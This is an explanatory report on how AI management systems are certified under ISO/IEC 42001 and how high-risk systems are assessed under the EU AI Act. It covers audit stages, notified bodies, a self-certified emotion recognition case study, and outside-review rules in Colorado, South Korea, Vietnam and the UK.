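An audit team leader normally needs experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information-security audits can count instead until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication. This concession was probably unavoidable for a new standard, but it means someone can currently lead an AI audit without having taken part in one before. A customer could reasonably ask the vendor who led its audit.

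The rules on independence are stricter. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits, and under NABCB's text it may not get around this ban by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment". Auditors can point out where a client might improve, but cannot recommend a specific solution. Someone who has advised a client should normally take no part in certifying it for at least two years. The certification body may not outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

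A certification body can still hold public training courses, and can visit a client before the audit if the only purpose is to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready. BSI (2025) sells a "pre-certification assessment", which it calls voluntary and advisory. This service is allowed if it only establishes scope and readiness, but not if the assessors tell the client how to fix its gaps.

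Independent consultants face no such limits, because they do not issue the certificate. The consultancy E Com Security Solutions advertises that every client it has guided obtained certification at the first attempt, and that it typically finishes the work within two weeks, from the first assessment to support during the audit. An advertisement is weak evidence of what certification bodies accept, but a company that built its whole management system in two weeks would have very few records for an auditor to examine.

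### Application, scope and audit time

The vendor begins by telling the certification body which activities and sites it wants certified, which processes it outsources, and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certification body can decline the application, for example because it lacks auditors who know the field. ISO/IEC 42006 defines the field by technique (such as computer vision), use (such as fraud detection), or both.

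The client proposes the scope, so it could leave out awkward parts of its business. To limit this, the certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects them. The client must also consider risks at the boundary of the scope. If the hiring vendor runs its tool on another company's servers, it must include that arrangement in its risk assessment even though the other company is outside the scope.

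Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the client intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its safeguards work. It then decides whether the auditors can do an adequate job without it. If they cannot, the audit does not take place until the client grants suitable access. A client can therefore keep its code and data to itself if the auditors are satisfied with other evidence, so a certificate does not prove that anyone outside the company has seen the model.

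According to the contents list from ISO (2025), Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets binding rules on audit time for certification bodies, and Annex B gives worked examples. The figures are in the paid text, which costs 159 Swiss francs. NABCB's checklist gives the factors that certification bodies consider under ISO/IEC 17021-1, including the client's complexity, number of sites, outsourcing, product risks and earlier audit results. Auditors can divide the calculated time among themselves but cannot reduce the total, and they need extra time if they have to evaluate corrections.

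ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 seem to differ on whether technical experts' hours count towards the official duration of an audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes them, whereas the times in ISO/IEC 42006 relate to the audit team and any technical experts on site. If a certification body counts the experts' hours, its auditors could spend less time on the client. The certification body must record and justify the duration, so a customer can ask the vendor for the figure and the justification.

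### Stage 1 and stage 2

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study the design of the management system. They read the documents that the standard requires, learn how the company assesses and treats its risks, and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. At the hiring vendor, they might notice that the impact assessment never mentions good applicants whom the tool rejects, and they would warn the vendor that this could become a nonconformity. The certification body reviews the stage 1 report before starting stage 2, which it may postpone or cancel if the problems are serious.

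In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company follows its own policies and procedures and whether its management system works. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to use interviews, observation, and a review of documents and records, and it allows other methods without naming any. The PCAOB ranks the three required methods as weaker evidence than independently repeating a safeguard. The auditors could therefore meet the standard's requirements with the weaker methods alone, without recalculating the hiring tool's selection rates or planting wrong rejections. They would probably pick a recent retraining of the model, ask for the test results and the approval, and check that the approver had the authority to give it.

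Stage 2 still covers more than paperwork, because ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the auditors to determine whether the client has identified the safeguards it needs and achieved its objectives for the management system. This makes the audit easier for a company with vague objectives. If the vendor's objective is to keep the impact ratio at or above 0.80, the auditors have to establish whether it did, but the minutes of four meetings might be enough if the objective is only to "review fairness every quarter".

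The auditors work from samples, and the rules in NABCB's checklist call for "appropriate sampling" without giving a minimum number of records. If the auditors draw ten of the vendor's model changes at random and find a complete test record for each, up to 26% of all the changes could still lack a complete record, at 95% confidence, by the formula used for the recruiters' sign-offs. The calculation does not apply if the auditors pick the changes by judgement, as they often do.

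Auditors must tell the client at the closing meeting that their findings are uncertain because they are based on samples, and the audit report must include a disclaimer about this. But the report goes to the client and the certification body must keep it confidential, so the client's customers usually see only the certificate. The certificate has no equivalent of the accountants' "limited" and "reasonable" assurance labels, so customers cannot tell from it how much work the auditors did.

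### Nonconformities and the decision

Auditors record each nonconformity against a specific requirement and describe the evidence for it. They must not downgrade it to an opportunity for improvement or suggest its cause or solution, which the client has to work out.

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. If the hiring vendor had done no impact assessment, that would probably be a major nonconformity. A single missing training record would be minor, but many similar lapses could together be major.

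A nonconformity's grade determines what must happen before the company is certified. For a major nonconformity, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected the problem and dealt with its cause. If the certification body cannot verify this within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the company's plan, so a company can be certified with known faults it has not yet fixed. The *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page of SQS, a Swiss certification body, gives a stricter account, in which a company receives no certificate until it has successfully implemented its corrections.

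The auditors recommend a decision, but other people at the certification body make it. This protects against auditors who have become too friendly with a client or do not want to admit that they missed something. The person who decides can have less technical knowledge than the auditors, as long as a different employee with the necessary expertise has reviewed the auditors' report. A third set of people handles any appeal by the client.

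### Three years of follow-up

The certificate lasts three years. The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year except the renewal year, and must do the first within 12 months of the decision to certify. These audits need not cover the whole management system, but they always include the company's internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities, recent changes and use of the certificate in advertising. If the auditors find nothing serious, the team leader's positive conclusion keeps the certificate valid without a separate decision by others.

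AWS had no findings in its first surveillance audit, in November 2025. Microsoft reported zero nonconformities for its Copilot assistant for the second year in a row, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*. A quick audit and a thorough one can both end with no findings, so an outsider cannot tell whether these results reflect careful management, though they may well do so.

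A certified company has to tell its certification body promptly about changes that could affect the management system. NABCB's examples include a new owner, new key managers and a major change of process, but not a new version of a model. The hiring vendor could probably retrain its tool without telling the certification body, as long as it followed its own retraining procedure. The auditors might look at the retraining at their next visit, up to a year later.

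In the third year the auditors review the effectiveness of the whole system and the earlier surveillance reports. They may repeat stage 1 if the company, its management system or the law has changed significantly. The company must correct any major nonconformity before the old certificate expires. If the company misses that date, the certification body can restore the certificate within six months once the outstanding work is complete. After that, the company needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

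The certification body can also visit at short notice, for instance to investigate a complaint. It must suspend a company's certificate if the company refuses regular audits, or if it persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. Suspension makes the certificate temporarily invalid and in most cases lasts no more than six months. If the company does not fix the problem in time, the certification body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part of the business from the certificate's scope.

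Certification bodies have to provide a certificate's status to customers on request, and SQS has an online search by registration number. The customer should also check that the certification body is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, since a firm can sell certificates without accreditation. Several large certification bodies obtained it only recently. DQS (2026) received it from ANAB in February 2026, and according to the think tank CEPA, BSI became the first body accredited under the British scheme in January 2026.

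### What real certificates cover

Two public certificates show how much the scope can vary. The certification body A-LIGN issued the first in October 2025 to Automation Anywhere, a US company that sells software for automating office work. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) covers all the AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, including its AI agents, its own models and the outside language models it uses. This scope is broad, but it refers to products hosted in cloud systems that Automation Anywhere manages, so a customer that runs the software on its own servers should ask whether the certificate applies. The only site is the head office in San Jose. Senior management, legal, procurement and customer support are "restricted inclusions", a term the certificate does not explain.

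LL-C issued the second certificate, *Certificate No. 450027* (2026), to Auditdata, a Danish software company, in April 2026. It covers a different kind of activity, the use of AI to support the development, operation and improvement of products, in consulting services and in internal processes. The scope names no AI product and is mainly about how the company's own staff use AI, though a customer might assume that the certificate covers AI features in Auditdata's software.

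Neither document shows which of the 38 safeguards the company excluded, what its impact assessments found, how long the audit lasted or whether any minor nonconformities remain open. Both give the version of the statement of applicability, and that statement is the most useful document for a customer to request next. Auditdata's is a second version, dated 12 March 2026, three weeks before the on-site audit ended. The safeguards may be older than this version, but a customer could ask how long they had been in use when the auditors tested them.

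Other companies have certified only part of their AI work. AWS's original certificate covered four named services. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. Anthropic lists its certificate in a support article about its commercial products and directs users of its consumer products to a different page, so consumers would need to read the certificate's scope to know whether it covers the version they use. A supplier's certification does not extend to its customers. AWS's customer FAQ, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, says that customers are not certified "by association", although building on a certified service may make their own audit easier.

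Even the list of certified companies is unreliable. CEPA lists OpenAI as holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists certificates for information security and privacy but none for AI management. The company's *Trust Portal* does not list one either.

There is no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. According to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), ISO's annual survey for 2024 covered 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. It counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001. The training company NovelVista cites unnamed "industry compilations" for an estimate of about 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-2026. A press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra, published in LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), puts the number below 400 and gives no source. The two figures may share a source, and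 both companies have something to sell, so at best they roughly indicate that certification for AI is still rare.

### Certificates and claims of safety

Certified companies often claim more than the audit can support. According to MarTech Series, the advertising-measurement firm IAS said its certificate demonstrates that its use of AI "is safe, responsible and transparent". In BSI's webinar, a client that makes medical software said the certificate means physicians can trust its system to give reliable and accurate guidance. Another client said it could now tell banks that "it's safe to let this system review your data".

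ISO/IEC 42001 auditors judge whether a company's management system is effective, including whether the company meets objectives it set itself. They do not have to measure how its AI systems perform, such as how often a medical system gives wrong advice. *CEDAR-42001* separates the two questions by adding a technical diagnosis beside each audit finding without changing the finding, and tries the method on the Cruise robotaxi crash. Lagonsin (2026) makes the same distinction in a trade press article, *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, reporting that the certificate held by a maker of biometric door-entry systems concerns its governance of AI, not how well each product performs.

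The certification rules forbid the stronger claim. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and both certificates described above contain such a warning. A company may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or refer to its certificate in a way that implies the certification body has approved a product. The certification body must not mislead in its own advertising, and it must act against misleading use of the mark or certificate, if necessary by suspending the certificate or going to court. BSI itself displayed the medical company's statement, which is hard to reconcile with these rules.

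BSI also sells a separate service in which its specialists test models and datasets submitted by clients for accuracy, bias and robustness. BSI describes this service as complementary to ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Clients would have little reason to pay for it if the certification audit already assessed these properties.

The certification body's insurance has a similar limit. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the body to have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to its clients' revenue. The required cover is for damage arising from failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and expressly excludes product liability. An applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected should therefore not expect compensation from the vendor's certification body.

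A certificate does not show that a company obeys the law, either. According to a note in NABCB's text, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditors must know the laws on AI and assess whether the management system enables the client to meet them. They might ask the hiring vendor how it keeps track of discrimination law, but would not rule on whether the tool discriminates unlawfully. In the EU, the certificate creates no legal presumption that a high-risk system meets the AI Act.

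The certificate's scope leaves a further gap, because the recruiters who missed most of the planted mistakes worked for the employer, not the vendor. The vendor could have had an excellent management system and an accurate certificate while such mistakes still got through. Only an audit of the employer could have covered the recruiters' work, and even then the auditors might have been satisfied with the complete set of sign-offs.

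### The case for certification

Certification has advantages over a single product test, whose results may no longer apply once the vendor retrains the model. A certified vendor needs a procedure for such changes, and auditors return every year to check that the vendor follows it. They also examine things that a product test would miss, such as whether anyone would receive the alarm email after the product manager left. A good impact assessment might have revealed the flaw in the alarm before the vendor built it, because someone would have had to ask what happens to applicants whom nobody interviews.

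Preparing for the audit can be valuable in itself. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, used the standard when it introduced an AI assistant for its staff. The company compared the requirements with its existing management systems, extended its information-security procedures to cover AI, and set up an internal audit programme and metrics for the assistant's effectiveness. This is one company's experience and does not show that the assistant became safer, but the company could not have known whether it had without metrics.

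Customers benefit too, because few of them could send their own auditors into a large AI company. CEPA argues that a certificate gives nervous corporate customers valuable evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI. It quotes Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia as saying that standards gave the company a structure for risk management, data security and privacy while the law lagged behind. CEPA also warns that small vendors may struggle to afford consultants and auditors, so a missing certificate may reflect a vendor's size more than the quality of its work.

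There is much less evidence that certification reduces harm. Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023*, a sales page from another certification body, advertises "fewer operational incidents" and a stronger defence before regulators, but gives no data. A fair test would compare incidents at certified companies with those at similar companies without a certificate. Even then, careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, which would make certification look more effective than it is.

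Aventra goes furthest, claiming in its press release that clients can "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that take months. Shortening the review is more defensible. A customer who has read the scope, the statement of applicability and, if the vendor will share it, the latest audit report can skip many general questions about policies and responsibilities. An employer buying a hiring tool could then use the time saved to test the tool with its own applicants and recruiters.

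## Assessing a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the hiring vendor will have to show that its tool itself meets the Act before selling it in the EU. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will not be enough. The vendor must complete a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity and add the CE marking. For a hiring tool, the law does not require anyone outside the company to check this work.

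The criteria are in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI.

### When the duties begin

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days before that date, delayed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the date moved back a year to 2 August 2028.

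Legislators said they delayed the date mainly because the standards that explain how to comply were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Legislators thought keeping the old date would have raised providers' costs more than was justified.

If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. One unit on the market is enough to exempt later units of the same version, so a vendor that lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell that version in 2029 without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

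A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", broadly one that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Retraining that shifts selection rates could qualify, so a vendor that retrains often may soon lose the exemption. An employer buying a hiring tool in 2028 should ask when the vendor first sold that version, because the date may explain why the tool has no declaration of conformity.

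### What Article 9 requires of safeguards

Under Article 9, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider foreseeable misuse, and adopt safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the safeguards must be such that the residual risk (the risk that remains) from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical limit and does not specify who judges acceptability, so in a self-assessment the provider decides.

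The legal article *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable residual risk with a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider would keep reducing a risk until further reductions cost far more than they were worth. The principle is harder to apply to hiring than to a factory, because the provider would be weighing its own costs against harm to applicants it never meets.

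Article 9 also indicates which safeguards should come first. The provider should eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, says that the article sets no order of priority and that a separate standard, EN 18228, does. The difference is small in practice because the article's wording already favours design. In the hiring case, the vendor could change the software so that recruiters cannot confirm a rejection until they have opened the CV, which would be a stronger safeguard than telling them in the manual to read it.

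Article 9 requires the provider to address only risks that it can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If the employer gave recruiters ten seconds per case instead of three minutes, the vendor could warn against this but could not hire more recruiters.

Testing must take place before the system goes on the market, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A vendor that measures an impact ratio of 0.74 and then chooses 0.70 as its minimum breaks this rule. A properly probabilistic threshold would also specify whether the minimum applies to the measured ratio or to the lower end of its 95% interval, which the hiring case left open.

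The provider still chooses the threshold, so a system can meet it even when it is too low to protect people. An assessor can catch this only by also challenging the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests before sale also reveal little about whether safeguards keep working. The Act relies on post-market monitoring for this, in which the provider collects and reviews experience from the system's use.

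### Who needs an outside assessor

The European Commission's *Article 43* page contains the rules for choosing a procedure, but its paragraph on regulated products predates the amendments. The table includes the new wording.

| Type of system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Internal control under Annex VI | None required |
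| Biometrics (point 1 of Annex III), if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Optional |
| Biometrics in all other cases | Annex VII | Notified body |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can issue if suitable standards are missing. A public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body if a biometric system needs the Annex VII procedure and will be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions.

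Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the hiring tool's vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. The vendor then declares that the tool conforms.

A provider can also conclude that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then record its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The hiring vendor could not use this exception, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act.

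AI that serves as a safety component of a product is high-risk only if the law governing that product requires a third-party assessment. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, show that this leaves a gap. Most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, so the high-risk rules don't cover AI used as a safety component in them, even if the device could endanger a patient's life. The 2026 amendments kept this link between the AI Act and product law.

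The amendments did close another gap. Under some product procedures, assessors examine a sample of the product but not the manufacturer's quality management. The Commission proposed adding a check of quality management but deleting the AI Act's extra checks on technical documentation, data and tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some assessors could then approve an organisation without examining its AI system. The final law requires both kinds of check.

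If their product law lets manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, they can still do so, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Machinery is now treated separately. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Commission's AI Office is responsible for third-party assessments of certain systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and of AI in very large online platforms. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

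### What a notified body does under Annex VII

A company that wants to sell software for reading emotions from faces, and has to use a notified body, follows the procedure set out on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page.

The company chooses a notified body, sends it the documents on its quality management system and declares that it has not made the same application elsewhere. The notified body checks the quality management system against Article 17. It would expect to find procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents, along with a clear allocation of responsibility. Article 17 allows smaller companies to meet these requirements on a smaller scale, but they must still be rigorous enough for their AI to comply with the Act. The notified body gives reasons for its decision.

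The company also applies for an assessment of the emotion software's technical documentation. This assessment is the main difference from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit because it leads to a conclusion about a particular system.

The notified body must receive full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its task. This access can be remote, for example through a software interface. An assessor could use it to count the photographs of people over 70 and check whether any appear in both the training and test sets.

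The notified body can then ask for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. The law does not prescribe a sample size or method. A notified body that accepts the company's results could therefore finish the assessment without running the software.

A notified body may access the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verification, found them insufficient and made a reasoned request. This protects trade secrets, but a certificate therefore does not prove that an outsider has examined the model's internal workings.

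If the software conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the software and states the conclusions and any conditions. Certificates for Annex III systems last at most four years before renewal. If the software does not conform, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the company has to retrain the software before it can apply again.

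The company must tell the notified body before making any change that could affect compliance or the software's purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For software that continues to learn after sale, changes that the company specified in advance in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. These rules on changes are stricter than those for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

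The notified body also periodically audits the quality management system. It can visit the premises where the company designs, develops and tests its software, and may retest certified systems. Annex VII sets no frequency for these audits and does not provide for visits to customers, such as an employer whose recruiters have stopped reading CVs.

### Standards and notified bodies at the end of 2026

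A provider that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

The first AI Act standard to reach this stage concerns quality management. The final version, EN 18286:2026, came out in summer 2026, though many guides still use the draft name, prEN 18286. The Commission announced the standard's Official Journal reference on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

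EN 18286 covers quality management, which comes under Article 17, so it helps the hiring vendor with the first of its three checks under Annex VI. It does not let a biometric provider avoid assessment by a notified body. To do that, the provider needs standards or common specifications for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, such as risk management and accuracy.

Other standards, at various stages of development, include EN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18285 on conformity assessment. VDE describes prEN 18285 as a future framework that will list the evidence needed for each requirement and divide the work between provider and assessor. Until notified bodies have such a framework, two of them could examine the same emotion software in quite different depth.

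These standards will affect how strict the Act is in practice, yet private standards organisations write them. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November to make the standards' development more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not published a reference to it as a harmonised standard under the Act. Another, practical reason is that the standard lets an organisation set its own objectives for managing AI, whereas the Act's quality management system must ensure that particular high-risk systems comply with the law. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article on a German data-protection site, accordingly treats ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as separate standards. A certified vendor can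 reuse many of its records but must still compare them with Article 17 and assess each tool.

The assessors also need different skills. Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for notified bodies that carry out Annex VII assessments. Meeting ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, does not by itself show that a certifier can assess a technical system.

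The supply of notified bodies is uncertain. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, national authorities started late. The text also adds a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. A provider of emotion software needs a body whose designation includes code AIB 0203, for emotion recognition. Other codes cover the technology, such as AIH 0204 for machine learning that processes images and video. Long experience of assessing other products, such as lifts, does not automatically qualify a notified body for either code.

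Notified bodies for products can temporarily assess the AI in those products without a separate AI Act designation if they have already shown that they meet certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. If authorities follow the recital, the power will help manufacturers that start early but will not relieve a shortage in August 2028.

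### A self-certified emotion recognition system

The best worked example of self-assessment is *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), in which Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald rebuilt the software behind RIOT, an art installation, then assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. RIOT shows visitors a film while a webcam records their faces, and the software changes the story according to the emotions it detects.

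The researchers used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a detailed questionnaire in which assessors give evidence on six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They covered only reliability and fairness. They had also rated other subjects as medium risk but lacked time to examine them.

The original software was no longer under development, so the researchers first built a close copy, which sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. Its documentation reported accuracy but not the sex, age or ethnicity of the people in the training images. The researchers used another program, FairFace, to estimate these characteristics and found that the images mostly showed white people.

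They then added a third set of photographs, built a larger model and trained it on images altered to imitate poor lighting, blur and head coverings.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Original images in the dataset | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Adjustable parameters in the model | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
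| Entropy (higher means less certain) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The rebuilt model was right more than half the time, but testing revealed that it gave the four emotions almost equal probabilities, a problem the accuracy figure did not show. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities, was very close to the natural logarithm of 4 (about 1.39), which is the value for a model that gives each emotion a probability of 25%.

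The researchers treat the later rise in confidence as evidence of greater reliability. That is only partly convincing, because a reliable model's confidence should match its accuracy. The old model was right about 54% of the time with 27% confidence, so its confidence was far too low. The improved model was right about 68% of the time with nearly 79% confidence. If both figures are averages over the same images, its confidence was more than ten percentage points too high. A notified body could reasonably ask for a test of how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

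The gain in accuracy is also less certain than it appears. The rebuilt model's accuracy was measured on validation images, and the improved model's on a test set drawn from a different mix of photographs, with half as many calm faces as before. A fair comparison would run both models on the same new photographs.

In the fairness results, the improved model was right for 69.8% of female and 66.2% of male faces. Its accuracy was nearly 70% for faces that FairFace had classified as Caucasian, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for African-American faces. The researchers considered the largest gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable, but gave no numerical limit for such gaps. FairFace's classification errors could make the true gaps larger or smaller.

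The model met the researchers' minimum accuracy of 60% for the whole test set, but its accuracy for people aged 70 and over was only 45.6%. The researchers could not find more photographs of older people and accepted the result because older people were not the installation's main audience. They noted that other uses would require fixing this low accuracy before certification.

That reasoning might satisfy Article 9 if the instructions for use clearly excluded older visitors, though a museum could hardly enforce this. Otherwise, the provider would have to explain why the remaining risk to older visitors was acceptable. The example also shows why a provider should define its thresholds for each group in advance. With 100 photographs of older people and 68 correct answers, the 95% interval would run from about 58% to 76%, so even a result equal to the overall average would not show that the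 model met the 60% minimum. With 200 photographs and the same success rate, the lower end would rise to about 61%.

The researchers concluded that the improved software satisfied the catalogue for the two subjects they examined. They acknowledge that they assessed their own system and that an independent assessor would provide additional validation. They also conclude that their certification does not amount to compliance with the AI Act.

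### Would the provider need a notified body?

The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so the researchers' own version may need no assessment. A company that sold the same software to museums could not rely on this exemption. Publishing the code under an open-source licence would not exempt it either, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems.

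The company should first check that the use is legal. The Act has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces and education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. An art installation for the public is outside that prohibition. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial images. The software fits that definition, so it comes under the biometric systems in Annex III.

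The company would currently need a notified body. The only standard with a reference in the Official Journal covers quality management. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so even a perfect score in it would not change the required procedure.

The answer could be different by December 2027. If harmonised standards covered all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 by then, and the company applied them in full, it could choose internal control and would not need a notified body. It would lose that choice if it applied only part of a standard, and it would need a notified body for any part that the Commission had published with a restriction. The software and its risks would be the same. The Act would allow self-assessment because the company had detailed rules to follow, even though nobody outside it would check that it had followed them.

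An assessor would still have much to do, because the study did not set up a quality management system or post-market monitoring and examined only two of the catalogue's six subjects. But the researchers recorded their data sources, tests and known weaknesses as they worked, which would make an outside assessment much easier.

### The dispute over self-assessment

Jacobs and colleagues object that internal control under Annex VI involves no outside assessor and requires only a single assessment of quality management and post-market monitoring, while Annex VII adds continuing surveillance. They argue that one inspection cannot settle whether a system complies if its behaviour changes or its workings are obscure. An assessor also needs to know how the organisation responds to unexpected behaviour, and can find that out only over time. Their employer accredits assessors, which gives them a professional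 interest in the matter, although they write in their own names.

The hiring tool supports this argument. The vendor's staff would have been checking their own work, and they could have completed all three checks in Annex VI with an alarm that did not cover wrongly rejected applicants, because the design, documentation and monitoring plan were consistent with one another.

The emotion recognition study offers some evidence both for and against self-assessment. Self-assessment led the researchers to find and correct serious weaknesses, but they also decided for themselves which subjects to leave out and which poor result to accept. They published those decisions, whereas a company under commercial pressure might prefer to keep them private.

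The main arguments for self-assessment are cost and capacity. According to a recital in the original Act, legislators limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had their experience in product safety and many AI risks were different. If every provider of hiring, education and credit software needed a notified body in December 2027, many might have to wait for an assessor, and the delay would hurt small companies most. The researchers were short of time even though they examined only two subjects for a fairly simple model, which gives some indication of the work involved.

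Providers that assess their own systems are still supervised. Market surveillance authorities can demand documents and order corrections, and a provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). This supervision works best when somebody notices the harm. People quickly notice a faulty lift, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made a mistake, let alone that it made the same mistake with many others.

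The capacity argument is strong for now, but it justifies a delay rather than a permanent exemption. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend Annex VII "or parts thereof" to the remaining Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough resources. Little evidence about internal control will exist before 2028, because the duties will only just have begun. The Commission could then start with the periodic audits alone. Providers would still assess their own systems before sale, without waiting for a notified body, but an outsider would later check whether their monitoring detected real failures.

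## Outside review in the laws of Colorado, South Korea, Vietnam and the United Kingdom

Governments outside the EU rely on outside reviewers to very different degrees. Vietnam requires an outside certificate for a few kinds of high-risk system. South Korea asks companies to seek one and tells public bodies to favour products that have one. Colorado's 2024 law gave a legal benefit for following ISO/IEC 42001, but the state later removed it. The United Kingdom has no general duty to obtain outside review, and its government has instead tried to improve the market for reviews.

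| Place | Status of outside review | Who may carry it out | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Neither required nor rewarded | Anyone the company chooses | Whatever the company chooses |
| South Korea | Encouraged, and rewarded in public purchasing | Private organisations with voluntary schemes | Mainly the product or service |
| Vietnam | Required for 6 of 46 listed kinds of high-risk system, optional for the other 40 | Bodies registered or recognised under Vietnamese law | The system |
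| United Kingdom | Encouraged by government policy | Anyone, without a licence | The system or the organisation |

### Colorado's abandoned credit for standards

Under Colorado's 2024 law, a company accused of a violation could defend itself if it had found and cured the problem through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be otherwise in compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (a voluntary guide to managing AI risks) or an equivalent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have helped to show compliance with that standard, but the company would still have needed evidence of how it found the problem and what it did next. The law did not require outside confirmation of compliance, so a company could also have claimed the defence without a certificate.

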